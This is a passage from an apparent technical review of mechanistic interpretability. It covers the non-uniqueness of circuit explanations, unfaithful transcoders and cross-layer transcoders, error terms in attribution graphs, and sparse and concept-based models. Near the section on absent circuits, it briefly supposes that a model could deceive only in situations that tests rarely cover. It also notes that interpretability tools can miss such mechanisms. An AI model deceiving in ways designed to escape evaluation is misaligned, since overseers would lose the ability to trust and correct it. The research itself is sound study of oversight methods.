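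Other variation reflects real differences inside the model. The same work extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts about subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits from different groups shared almost no links. Two such circuits can both be correct, since each explains how the model handles a different kind of sentence, but neither covers the whole task.

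### Whether passing the tests shows that an explanation is true

The case against relying on the accepted tests has three premises:

1. The accepted criteria, such as circuit faithfulness and interchange intervention accuracy, define a good explanation.
2. Incompatible explanations of the same behaviour in the same model meet these criteria.
3. Incompatible explanations cannot all be true.

If so, meeting the criteria does not show that an explanation is true. The conclusion follows from the premises, so critics have to reject a premise or argue that the conclusion does little harm.

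One objection to the second premise is that toy networks may not be representative of language models. Méloux and colleagues accept that language models could be different but argue that someone would have to show why the problem disappears. They trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They also found that the number of explanations rose as networks grew and fell as networks learned more tasks. Language models are much larger and trained on far more tasks, so these results give reasons to expect both more explanations and fewer.

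Evidence from pretrained models is more direct. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) used two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. Yavuz chose 12 neurons for each question and overwrote their activations with those from a question that asks only for the first step ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). In 28 of 32 cases across three small models, the model then preferred the intermediate answer, here Simba. Overwriting random neurons never had this effect. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12, and in 17 of the 28 cases found at least two subsets with no neuron in common that each switched the preference. This happened more often when the model was less confident, though Yavuz set the confidence threshold after seeing some of the results.

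So the toy results are not limited to tiny networks. However, the results from larger models show only that different parts can pass the same test, which is a weaker finding than showing that incompatible algorithms can.

Some competing explanations may describe the same mechanism. The effects of Yavuz's 12 neurons are mostly additive, so two separate subsets may each be large enough to change the model's answer while belonging to one mechanism spread over all 12.

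In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility on whole circuits. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task that involves copying a token from earlier in the prompt, and varied how common the tokens were. In the largest model, even circuits from repeated searches with equally common tokens had an average overlap (Jaccard index) of only 0.385. But links that seemed specific to rare tokens helped almost as much with common ones. In every model except the smallest, the links shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Activations were also interchangeable between rare and common tokens. The tests did detect real differences in small transformers trained to follow two different rules.

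Two explanations are therefore not necessarily rivals just because they list different links. The counts from the toy models probably also include some explanations that don't really conflict. Two of the four formulas that passed for XOR are "not both, and at least one" and "not (both or neither)". They use the same neurons and differ only in which activation counts as 1. The NAND and NOR readings also no longer conflict if the description lets a neuron take three values instead of two.

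This reduces the number of true rivals, but the criteria are still inadequate. Each two-valued reading passed the tests as a complete explanation, and the tests didn't require the three-valued description that would reconcile the readings.

**Stricter criteria would narrow the set.** This is the most promising reply, but asking for the smallest circuit is not enough, as the example with A and B showed. The smallest circuit can also be hard to find. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a network with three hidden units. The first two each compute ReLU(x), the third passes on x, and the output is the first minus the second plus the third, which equals x. On inputs between 0 and 1, removing any one unit makes the output wrong, so a search that removes units one at a time keeps all three. However, either the first or the third unit alone gives the right output.

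More demanding tests can distinguish between such explanations. The first unit gives 0 for every negative input, while the network and the third unit give x, so testing negative inputs rules out the first unit. In the network with A and B, a researcher can set A to 0 while X is 1. The network still outputs 1 because of B, but the circuit made of A alone outputs 0, which rules it out. Setting B to 0 instead rules out the circuit made of B alone, leaving only the circuit that contains both.

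Testing on new inputs also helps rule out overly complex alignment maps. When Sutter and colleagues tested a map on names that were absent from its training data, its accuracy was low, so it would have failed a requirement that maps work on unfamiliar inputs. These results show that better tests can eliminate bad explanations, but they don't show that exactly one explanation of a language model's behaviour would remain.

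**A useful explanation need not be unique.** On this view, a behaviour can have more than one correct explanation, but that doesn't matter much. Méloux and colleagues raise this point themselves, noting that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. If an engineer only wants to change a model's answer, it may not matter which of two sets of neurons they use, provided the change works wherever the model will run.

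The comparison with physics holds only if the rival explanations agree on every input, and researchers usually know only that they agree on the inputs tested. The two one-unit circuits above work equally well for inputs between 0 and 1, but one of them is wrong for every negative number. Uniqueness also matters more when a company or regulator files an explanation as evidence about a model. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) examines this use and concludes that circuit-level evidence is not robust to switching between defensible analyses.

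## How a replacement model can be accurate and still wrong about the mechanism

Transcoders only imitate the original model, so they add a source of error that circuits drawn directly in the model do not have. Olah traces the problem to the switch from SAEs to transcoders. For an SAE, it is enough that the features are understandable and reconstruct the activation, but a transcoder can predict a layer's output almost perfectly while computing it in a different way. Two small networks with known mechanisms show how this can happen.

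### A transcoder that memorises a data point

Olah's network takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values. It uses two ReLU neurons for each number:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

If $x_i$ is −0.4, the first neuron gives 0 and the second gives 0.4. In the basic training data, each number is either 0 or a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learns almost exactly the same two features for each number.

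Olah then made one input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, come up again and again. In one experiment it made up 5% of the data. The network has no special treatment for $p$ and still handles each number separately, but the transcoder learned a feature for $p$ as a whole:

$$y \mathrel{+}= p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b).$$

For example, when $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, the input $p$ gives $p \cdot x = 3$, so the feature has strength 1 and correctly outputs $p$. On the input $(1, 0, 0, \ldots)$ the product is only 1, so the feature stays off. The transcoder's separate features for the first three numbers have also shifted so that they no longer activate on $p$. Anyone reading this circuit would wrongly conclude that the network had memorised $p$.

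Memorisation of this kind needs both repetition and sparsity pressure. Both solutions give the right output, but the faithful one uses three active features on $p$ and the memorised one uses a single feature, so the sparsity penalty favours memorising. Without the penalty, neither solution is favoured. Repetition matters because the special feature reduces the penalty only when $p$ occurs, and an exact combination of random values almost never recurs by chance. When Olah varied repetition and sparsity pressure, the amount of memorisation depended on their product.

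Language models memorise some passages, and a transcoder feature for such a passage is correct. But the feature would look the same if only the transcoder had memorised the passage.

### Comparing how the two respond to small changes

The network and the transcoder give the same output at $p$ but respond differently to small changes around it. Suppose the first number falls from 1 to 0.9. The network changes only the first output, so its first three outputs are (0.9, 1, 1). In the transcoder, the memorised feature drops to strength 0.9 and lowers all three, giving (0.9, 0.9, 0.9).

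A layer's *Jacobian* is a table of these responses. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which output $i$ changes with input $j$. For the first three numbers at $p$, the two Jacobians are

$$J_{\text{network}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

*Jacobian matching* adds the sum of the squared differences between the entries, here 6, to the transcoder's training loss. Computing whole Jacobians would be extremely expensive for a real layer, so Olah nudges the input in a random direction $v$ and compares the two responses:

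$$\mathbb{E}_v\, K\, \lVert J_{\text{MLP}}\,v - J_{\text{Transcoder}}\,v \rVert^2 .$$

In the example, nudging any one of the three numbers gives a squared difference of 2. With $K = 3$, the average is again 6.

In the toy model this removed the memorised feature, although the features for the first three numbers remained slightly distorted. A transcoder can also exploit barely active features with steep slopes, which change the Jacobian a great deal but add little to the sparsity penalty. Olah found that a penalty closer to a simple count of active features reduces this problem.

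A perfect Jacobian match may not be desirable, because of superposition. Suppose a model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also help to represent other things. When that feature is active, Olah expects the Jacobian to contain one strong response for the feature and nine weak ones from the neurons' other roles. A transcoder that reproduced the weak responses would be copying interference from the shared neurons. A closer match should therefore help up to a point, but we can't tell from this argument what score to aim for.

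Olah describes these results as preliminary and has low confidence in them. Measurements suggest that the problem also occurs in real models. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports a similarity of about 0.3 between the Jacobians of the transcoder and the MLP, where 1 would be a perfect match. Almost all of that similarity came from features that closely copy a single neuron, and the remaining features alone reached only about 0.05. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues found that the match seemed to get worse as transcoders grew, so larger dictionaries may not solve the problem.

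Part of the shortfall comes from the transcoder's design. A transcoder with 50 active features can respond to small changes in at most 50 independent directions, while an MLP can respond in many more. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues got a better match from a different replacement layer, in which each active unit applies a whole linear transformation instead of writing along one direction. They also use addition as an example of what a transcoder can miss. Transcoders find "lookup table" features, such as one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Other research suggests that models arrange numbers in a geometric structure that makes addition simple. The lookup table is accurate in a sense, but it leaves out that structure.

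Transcoders have done well in at least one test where the true mechanism is known. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares them with SAEs on a model in which every MLP output is, by design, a combination of a few vectors from a fixed list. The transcoders did better on every measure, even though an SAE is given the output it has to reconstruct, while a transcoder has to predict that output from the MLP's input. This is encouraging, but the model's design suits sparse methods unusually well.

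### A cross-layer transcoder that skips a step

An ordinary transcoder can differ only so much from the model's mechanism, because it has to produce the right output after a single layer. Olah compares this to forcing two sorting algorithms to have the same memory contents after every step, which would probably make them the same algorithm. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is less constrained. It also has to reproduce every layer's output, but a feature that reads at the first layer can write the second layer's output directly, without using anything the first layer computed.

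Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, built a network by hand to see whether this happens. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. The first layer has four neurons:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a - b - 1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b - a - 1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c - d - 1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d - c - 1).$$

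If a and b differ, either e or f is 1, and if they are equal, both are 0. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer has one neuron, $i = \text{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$, which is 1 only if both pairs differ. Every value has its own direction in the residual stream, so there is no superposition.

The CLT, trained on all 16 possible inputs, reconstructed both layers perfectly. With enough sparsity pressure, it did so without activating any second-layer features. Eight first-layer features formed a lookup table that produced the whole reconstruction. Four of them each activated on one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and wrote the intermediate values and the final answer together. The other four activated when a pair was equal and corrected the intermediate values.

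Here is a simplified version for the input a = 1, b = −1, c = 1, d = −1, in which the CLT feature is $\text{ReLU}(a - b + c - d - 3)$:

| | Network | CLT |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | e = 1, g = 1 | One feature activates and writes e = 1, g = 1 |
| Second layer | i = ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1 | No feature activates; the first-layer feature writes i = 1 |
| Second layer if e is set to 0 in between | i = ReLU(0 + 1 − 1) = 0 | i = 1 |

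The network computes i from e and g. The cross-layer transcoder's circuit computes all three directly from the inputs, and e and g have no effect on i. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same network also had perfect reconstruction, but their second-layer features take e, f, g and h as inputs, as the real neuron does.

### Why extra decoders cost almost nothing

A wide, shallow network can often approximate a deep one, and a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is in effect a very wide, shallow network. Shallow versions usually need many more features, but the sparsity penalty applies to active features, so a large lookup table incurs little penalty as long as few entries are active at once.

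The penalty also charges very little for writing to additional layers. Ameisen and colleagues join all of a feature's decoder vectors end to end and use the length of the result. The cost of one active feature is

$$\tanh\big(c \times \text{strength} \times \text{length of the joined decoders}\big).$$

Suppose a feature of strength 1 writes to nine layers, with a decoder of length 1 for each. The joined decoder vector has length $\sqrt{9} = 3$, so with $c = 1$ the sparsity penalty is $\tanh 3 \approx 0.995$. Nine separate features, each writing to one layer, would have a total penalty of $9 \times \tanh 1 \approx 6.85$. In a top-k CLT, which limits only the number of active features, extra decoders add nothing to the penalty.

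This lower penalty also makes CLTs useful, because it lets one Texas feature replace a chain of near-copies in successive layers. Ameisen and colleagues report that the average path from input to output is 2.3 steps in CLT graphs, compared with 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. But the training loss does not distinguish between a feature that persists through several layers and one that skips a real intermediate step.

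Ameisen and colleagues describe a possible case. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph built from per-layer transcoders contains Copenhagen features that activate a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other. The graph built from the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) does not show this interaction. If the original model also works this way, the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful.

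Lange and colleagues suggest penalising the length of each decoder separately, which would remove the discount, or letting features write only to the next few layers. They had not tested either change. Another researcher tried the separate penalty on CLTs for Qwen 3 and saw little difference in how active features were spread across layers.

### Evidence from GPT-2 and Gemma 2

If cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) tend to skip steps, their early layers should have unusually many active features. Lange and colleagues trained a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 features per layer. The first layer of the CLT often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. The per-layer transcoders, which were also trained jointly, had similar numbers in every layer, so the activations themselves are unlikely to explain the difference.

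A comparison on Gemma 2 2B used existing transcoders to measure how much each layer's features contributed to the most likely next token. With per-layer transcoders, the total contribution grew roughly in line with depth. With the cross-layer transcoder (CLT), nearly all of it came from the first two layers. This comparison is less controlled because different groups trained the two sets of transcoders.

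*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* adds preliminary evidence from cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The more a feature writes to later layers, the less it resembles any neuron in its own layer, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. This could be because the cross-layer links are unfaithful. It could also be because several layers really do compute the feature together, in which case no single neuron would match it.

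The usual scores do not reveal the problem. In a review, Shabalin, Piotrowski, Tigges and colleagues report that cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) generally do better than per-layer transcoders on the *replacement score*, which measures the share of a graph's influence that comes through features rather than error terms. A shortcut that reduces error can raise this score even if the original model does not use that shortcut.

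Lange and colleagues also found a prompt on which the two methods give very different explanations. The MIT License, a standard software licence, contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell", and Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" after "and/or". In the per-layer graph, one group of late features promotes forms of "sell", including "sold" and "selling". Another group responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs. Together they raise the probability of "sell" to almost 100%. On this account, the model applies general grammar and adds a small memorised correction.

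The CLT has no features corresponding to the verb-list features. Its features for "sell" connect mainly to features in the first two layers, most of which either identify particular tokens or are always active. On this account, the model just looks up a memorised text.

Some evidence favours the per-layer account. The verb-list features activated in the expected place on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence that the model could not have memorised. But nobody knows the true mechanism, so the CLT could be right and the intermediate step could be an artefact of the per-layer transcoders. The steering result shows that these directions can affect a verb's tense, but not that the model relies on them when it recites the licence.

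### Whether a skipped step matters if the predictions are right

One critic of the XOR experiment replied that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. The critic suggested running the CLT on values other than 1 and −1, where its outputs should differ from the network's. Lange agreed that this would be worth testing but argued that faithfulness is a stronger requirement than correct prediction. Two models could multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in schools, and comparing their outputs would not reveal the difference.

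The simplified CLT above supports Lange on this point. If it has four features of the same form, one for each input that makes the answer true, its final answer matches the network's whenever all input values are between −1 and 1, including fractions. The two can differ only outside that range. For example, with a = 4, b = −1 and c = d = 1, the network gives 3 and the CLT gives 4. A CLT with other weights might fail the critic's test sooner, but passing that test would not show that the missing step was unimportant.

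A second critic asked why it matters that the CLT uses one layer if it could still be accurate. Lange answered that the purpose of a CLT is to help researchers learn how the original model solved the task, not to achieve perfect reconstruction.

Skipped steps matter most when an explanation is used to control the model. The critics have a point if explanations are used only to predict outputs from inputs, but anyone who wants to change the model also needs to predict the effect of an intervention. The last row of the table gives an ordinary input for which that prediction is wrong. Someone relying on the CLT would expect setting e to 0 to leave the answer unchanged, but the intervention would flip it.

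Intervening on the original model can catch such errors, but not every intervention does. When Ameisen and colleagues change a CLT feature, they alter what it writes to a range of layers without letting the model recompute those layers. In the XOR example, suppressing the feature across both layers would remove e, g and i together, just as the CLT's circuit predicts, so the test would pass even though the circuit is missing the middle step. Lange and colleagues recommend breaking the link between the layers instead. The behaviour should survive if the later layer only reinforces what the earlier one wrote, and fail if the later layer computes something new from it.

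### What the absence of a circuit shows

Skipped steps are a particular problem for claims that a model lacks some mechanism. Barez and colleagues give the example of researchers who search a replacement model for "deception circuits" and find none. The researchers cannot conclude that the original model has none, because the two models may compute the same outputs differently. In the XOR network, a search of the CLT for a feature that combines the two intermediate results would find nothing, although the network has a neuron that combines them.

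*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares a replacement model to a model organism, an animal that biologists study in place of another. Showing that a replacement model's outputs match the original's can rule out only mechanisms that would produce different outputs in the tests. This check is especially weak for deception, since a model might deceive only in situations that the tests and the transcoder's training data rarely include. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that even a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with no error on its training data could have learned a different function and fail on unfamiliar inputs.

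It is easier to check that a mechanism is present than that it is absent. If a replacement model contains a feature that seems to drive deception, researchers can suppress it in the original model and see whether the behaviour changes. If they find no such feature, they have nothing to suppress. They can still look for signs that the replacement model missed something, such as a layer with clearly active neurons but no active features, or a step that appears with per-layer transcoders but not with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Such signs can cast doubt on a negative result, but the replacement model may have missed a mechanism even if researchers find none of them.

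Barez and colleagues propose two remedies. The first is to test the replacement model against the original with interchange interventions, or even train it to pass them. The second is to derive a mathematical limit on how far the two computations can differ, given how well the replacement reconstructs the original. The XOR network shows that reconstruction alone cannot provide this limit for CLTs, because the CLT had zero reconstruction error there but omitted an entire step of the computation.

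## Why faithful explanations are hard to obtain for large models

In the XOR example, the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) skipped a step even though its reconstruction was perfect. In large models, reconstruction is never perfect, and there are other obstacles. The most detailed measurements come from Anthropic's 2025 circuit-tracing work, in which Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs for a small 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

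| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Prompts on which the replacement model has the same top next token as the original (18-layer model) | 50% |
| Reconstruction error, 18-layer model | 11.5% |
| Reconstruction error, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21.7% |
| Share of influence that runs through features rather than error terms, in one example graph | 0.61 |
| Rank correlation between predicted and measured effects of one feature on another (20 prompts) | 0.72 |
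| Prompts on which the graphs gave satisfying insight (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | About a quarter |

The 50% figure is for the research model, though people sometimes quote it as if it applied to Haiku. The research model's CLT has about half the reconstruction error of Haiku's. The test was also harder than ordinary text because it included only tokens that the original model predicts correctly with less than 80% confidence.

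The last row is a judgement by Lindsey and colleagues, who made the graphs. They add that their published examples are the successes, and that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Researchers can still discover mechanisms with a method that works on a quarter of prompts, but it is much less useful to someone who needs to explain one particular answer, such as a harmful one, and cannot pick an easier prompt.

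### What the error terms hide

The error terms make the local replacement model match the original exactly, but they leave gaps in the graph because they have outgoing links but no incoming ones, and nobody can interpret them. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model refuses a request for malware written in scrambled spelling. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error terms, so the graph contains features related to refusal but does not show what activated them.

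If Haiku's 21.7% is based on squared lengths, as the training loss is, these terms are typically about $\sqrt{0.217} \approx 0.47$ times as long as the MLP outputs they are part of.

Two scores measure how much a graph depends on error terms. The replacement score counts only influence that can be traced through the graph from the prompt's tokens to the output. The *completeness score*, which is unrelated to the circuit measure of the same name, gives partial credit by measuring how much of each important node's input comes from something other than an error term. Suppose the output depends on a single feature, and half of that feature's input comes from an error term. The replacement score is 0.5, but the completeness score is 0.75 if the feature and the output count equally.

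In the example graph from the table, the CLT scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. Per-layer transcoders scored 0.78 and 0.37 on the same prompt. The completeness scores are almost equal, but the replacement scores differ widely because losses multiply along a path and CLT graphs have shorter paths. If 80% of the input at every step comes from identified sources, a path of 2.3 steps, the CLT average, keeps $0.8^{2.3} \approx 0.60$ of the influence. With 78% and the per-layer average of 3.7 steps, the result is $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$. These estimates are rough, and the path lengths don't come from this prompt, but the results are close to the measured replacement scores.

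Completeness can stay high even when an explanation has failed. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) changed a single fact stored in a model and kept using the CLT trained on the unedited version. On prompts about that fact, the median replacement score fell by about 0.3, but completeness fell by only about 0.06 because the error terms absorbed what the CLT could no longer represent. Training the CLT further on general text from the edited model did not restore the replacement score. A developer who updates a model therefore can't assume that an old replacement model still covers what changed.

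Later work has achieved better scores, mostly on smaller models. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama model. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model matched the original's next token 98.7% of the time, though only on a narrow set of task prompts. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports 59% token accuracy for GPT-2 small, much closer to Anthropic's 50%. In a joint review of replications by several groups, Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that error terms still often prevent researchers from tracing the important circuits.

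Making the replacement model behave more like the original does not necessarily make its features account for more of the computation. One experiment in the review trained GPT-2 transcoders to match the original model's output probabilities. The divergence between the two sets of probabilities fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score, which measures how much of the computation the features account for, also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

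### How small errors compound over many layers

The research model's CLT replaces 17 MLPs. If each replacement independently left the top next token unchanged 96% of the time, all 17 together would do so $0.96^{17} \approx 50\%$ of the time, matching the agreement Ameisen and colleagues measured. At the same rate, agreement would be 29% for 30 layers and 4% for 80. Real errors are not independent, so these figures only illustrate how quickly small errors in each layer can compound across a model.

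Much depends on whether later layers shrink an error or amplify it. Suppose each layer adds an error equal to 1% of the length of the residual stream and multiplies the error it receives by $g$. If all the errors point the same way, the total after $L$ layers is

$$e_L = 1\% \times (1 + g + g^2 + \dots + g^{L-1}).$$

| Factor $g$ | Error after 10 layers | Error after 30 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5% | 9.6% |
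| 1.0 | 10% | 30% |
| 1.1 | 16% | 164% |

Errors in unrelated directions partly cancel. With $g = 1$, 30 of them would add up to about $\sqrt{30} \times 1\% \approx 5.5\%$.

Error terms remove this build-up on the original prompt, but they are fixed, so they are no longer accurate once a researcher changes something inside the model. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the local replacement model and in the original, and compared the effects. One layer after the change, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. For two vectors of equal length, a cosine of 0.8 gives a normalised squared error of $2 - 2 \times 0.8 = 0.4$, so these figures would fit an error that was mostly in direction.

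The mismatch then grew considerably from layer to layer. The predicted direction got worse gradually, but the predicted size could be far off. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this happens because the local replacement model holds the rescaling factors fixed. Larger dictionaries reconstructed the activations better but did not fix the mismatch, and their errors in size were worse.

The graphs are more accurate about individual links. When the researchers ablated each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, the predicted ranking of its effects on other features had a correlation of 0.72 with the actual ranking. However, this test held attention fixed, which almost guarantees that the direct effect of one feature on another matches the graph. The test is therefore informative mainly about indirect effects, such as whether suppressing A changes C by way of B. Researchers also often had to push a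 feature to a negative multiple of its normal strength to change the output, although setting it to zero should have been enough. One likely reason is that the features capture only part of each mechanism.

### Why the model attends where it does

Attribution graphs hold the original model's attention patterns fixed, so they cannot show why the model attended where it did, which for some prompts is what mainly needs explaining.

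When a passage mentions Aunt Sally and later ends with "Aunt", models complete it with "Sally" by using an attention head that finds the word that followed "Aunt" earlier. Haiku's graph shows only that "Sally" in the text leads to "Sally" in the output. Older methods had already explained this mechanism, so Ameisen and colleagues call the result a kind of regression. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options but does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. In a separate investigation, the researchers found three features that activate on correct answers and play a crucial role.

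Unfreezing attention makes the graph much more complicated. The score that determines how much one position attends to another is a product of two vectors, one from each position. With 100 active features at each position, one head's score for one pair of positions splits into $100 \times 100 = 10{,}000$ contributions, one for each pair of features. Researchers have since extended attribution graphs to include these feature pairs. But *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) points out that the results are seldom simple, because the computation is spread over many heads. CLT-Forge still froze attention in 2026.

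### Rare features and larger dictionaries

Some reconstruction error exists because the dictionary has no feature for what the model is representing. Rare properties are the hardest to cover. Haiku's largest CLT has 30 million features and was trained on about 16 billion tokens. A property that occurs once in 10 million tokens would appear about 1,600 times in that data. In the 300 million tokens that Draye and colleagues used for their Llama model, it would appear about 30 times.

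Larger dictionaries reduce the error, with diminishing returns, but the compute required rises steeply. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip. For the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, with 5 million features and three times as much training data, the estimate is 3,844 hours. Storage is also a problem. According to the joint review, saving the activations of every layer of a one-billion-parameter Llama model for a billion tokens takes more than 130 terabytes. CLT-Forge compresses the activations for its 300-million-token run from about 20 terabytes to 4, although this adds some error. The run took 17 hours on eight H100s, which makes small CLTs feasible for academic groups to train.

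Adding features can also make an explanation harder to use, because broad features split into narrow ones. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. The features also became more specific as the CLT grew. A smaller CLT might give more general features, but it would leave more of the computation in the error terms.

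### Graphs that are too large and too specific

Even good features can produce an unreadable graph. For one prompt that asks for an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87. Pruning it to 55 nodes lowered the score to 0.70, and pruning it to 27 lowered the score to 0.58. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the behaviour their final, hand-grouped diagrams explain, because the diagrams leave out necessary but dull parts, such as features for "this is a math problem".

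The graph also applies to only one prompt. The joint review compares it to an execution trace, a record of what a program did on one run. The graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general.

GPT-2 small can complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year, and earlier research had found neurons that promote years above the one in the prompt. In its replication, Goodfire built a graph from the 1711 prompt and then tested the graph's most influential features on about 100 other starting years. One of the top features promoted large numbers almost regardless of the starting year, so it could support 62 as an answer even when the war began in 1790. Another was active only for starting years between 06 and 14. Both features make sense as part of an explanation for 1711, but neither is a general rule for "later than".

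A more general account could use the connections between features, which are the same for every prompt. But millions of features share the residual stream, so almost all of them have some connection. Many of the strongest connections join features that never activated together in a sample of about 150 million tokens, and these probably have no effect on normal text. Filtering by how often features activate together gives more sensible results, but it can discard real connections in which one feature keeps another off. Graphs for single prompts have a similar gap because they leave out inactive features. For example, Haiku has features for declining to answer that are normally active and that familiar names suppress. When the model invents an answer, it does so partly because these features are off.

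### Expert routing

In a *mixture-of-experts* model, a layer contains many separate MLPs, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. One layer of Google's Gemma 4 26B-A4B has 128 experts and uses eight at a time, which allows about 1.4 trillion combinations. An ordinary transcoder has to imitate a single function, but the function this layer computes depends on which experts the router selects.

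Bistras and Johnson (2026), in *The Router Already Knows*, gave each expert in one layer its own small dictionary, which was used only when the router selected that expert. The transcoder explained 43.2% of the variance in the experts' outputs. When they scrambled which dictionary went with which expert, the figure fell to 11.8%, partly because scrambling also removed the transcoder's information about which expert's output to predict. A control with the same number of features, grouped by the router's ranking of the experts instead of by expert, explained 34.7%.

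Keeping track of the experts clearly helps, but even the best version, trained on only 10 million tokens, left more than half the variance unexplained. Longer training might improve it. Bistras and Johnson did not test whether the features are causally faithful. A transcoder for the experts also does not explain the router. A graph could hold the routing fixed, as current graphs do with attention, but it would miss any intervention that works by sending a token to different experts.

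### Training models with very few connections

Another approach is to train a model in a way that makes it easier to explain. Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, trained transformers in which most weights are zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places in the residual stream, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

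They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model with the same overall prediction loss. One circuit, which closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark, has 12 nodes and 9 links:

1. An early MLP produces one signal that marks any opening quotation mark, and another that is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
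2. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string.
3. The sign of the copied signal determines which mark the model predicts.

This account includes the attention step, which an attribution graph would leave out.

A second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 in 10 tokens but only 0.02 in 100, so the model should make mistakes on long nested lists. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability. These failures are better evidence than a high circuit score because nobody had used them to find the circuit.

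However, the approach has only worked on a small scale. Gao and colleagues studied three circuits, which they picked by hand for their apparent simplicity, and spent about a day on each. They also consider their ablation tests insufficient and say that some form of causal scrubbing is ultimately necessary. Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they do not expect the method to produce a frontier model.

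Work in 2026 has made small sparse models more useful for research. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. *Sparse Transformer*, the testbed with a known mechanism, is also small, and its limited capacity restricts how abstract its features can be.

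Gao and colleagues also tried linking a sparse model to an existing dense one, using small networks that translate activations between the two. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change into a four-layer dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output the other mark. The effect was weaker on a second task. This method could eventually allow researchers to study narrow behaviours such as deception in large models. But the linked sparse model is a replacement model, so they would again have to show that it uses the same mechanism as the original.

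### Training models to use named concepts

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, reached a much larger scale by imposing a weaker constraint. Their Steerling-8B has 8 billion parameters and generates text by filling in masked tokens. A concept module sits between the last transformer layer and the step that scores the possible tokens. It splits the final activation into named concepts and a remainder, so the logit of any token $y$ is an exact sum:

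$$\text{logit}_y = \sum_i c_i\,(v_i \cdot w_y) + r \cdot w_y .$$

Here $c_i$ is the strength of concept $i$, $v_i$ is its direction, $w_y$ is the vector for token $y$, and $r$ is whatever the named concepts do not cover. If a concept for contract law has strength 2 and $v_i \cdot w_y = 0.7$, it adds 1.4 to the logit of $y$. These concepts are part of the model itself, whereas a transcoder's features belong to a second network that might work differently.

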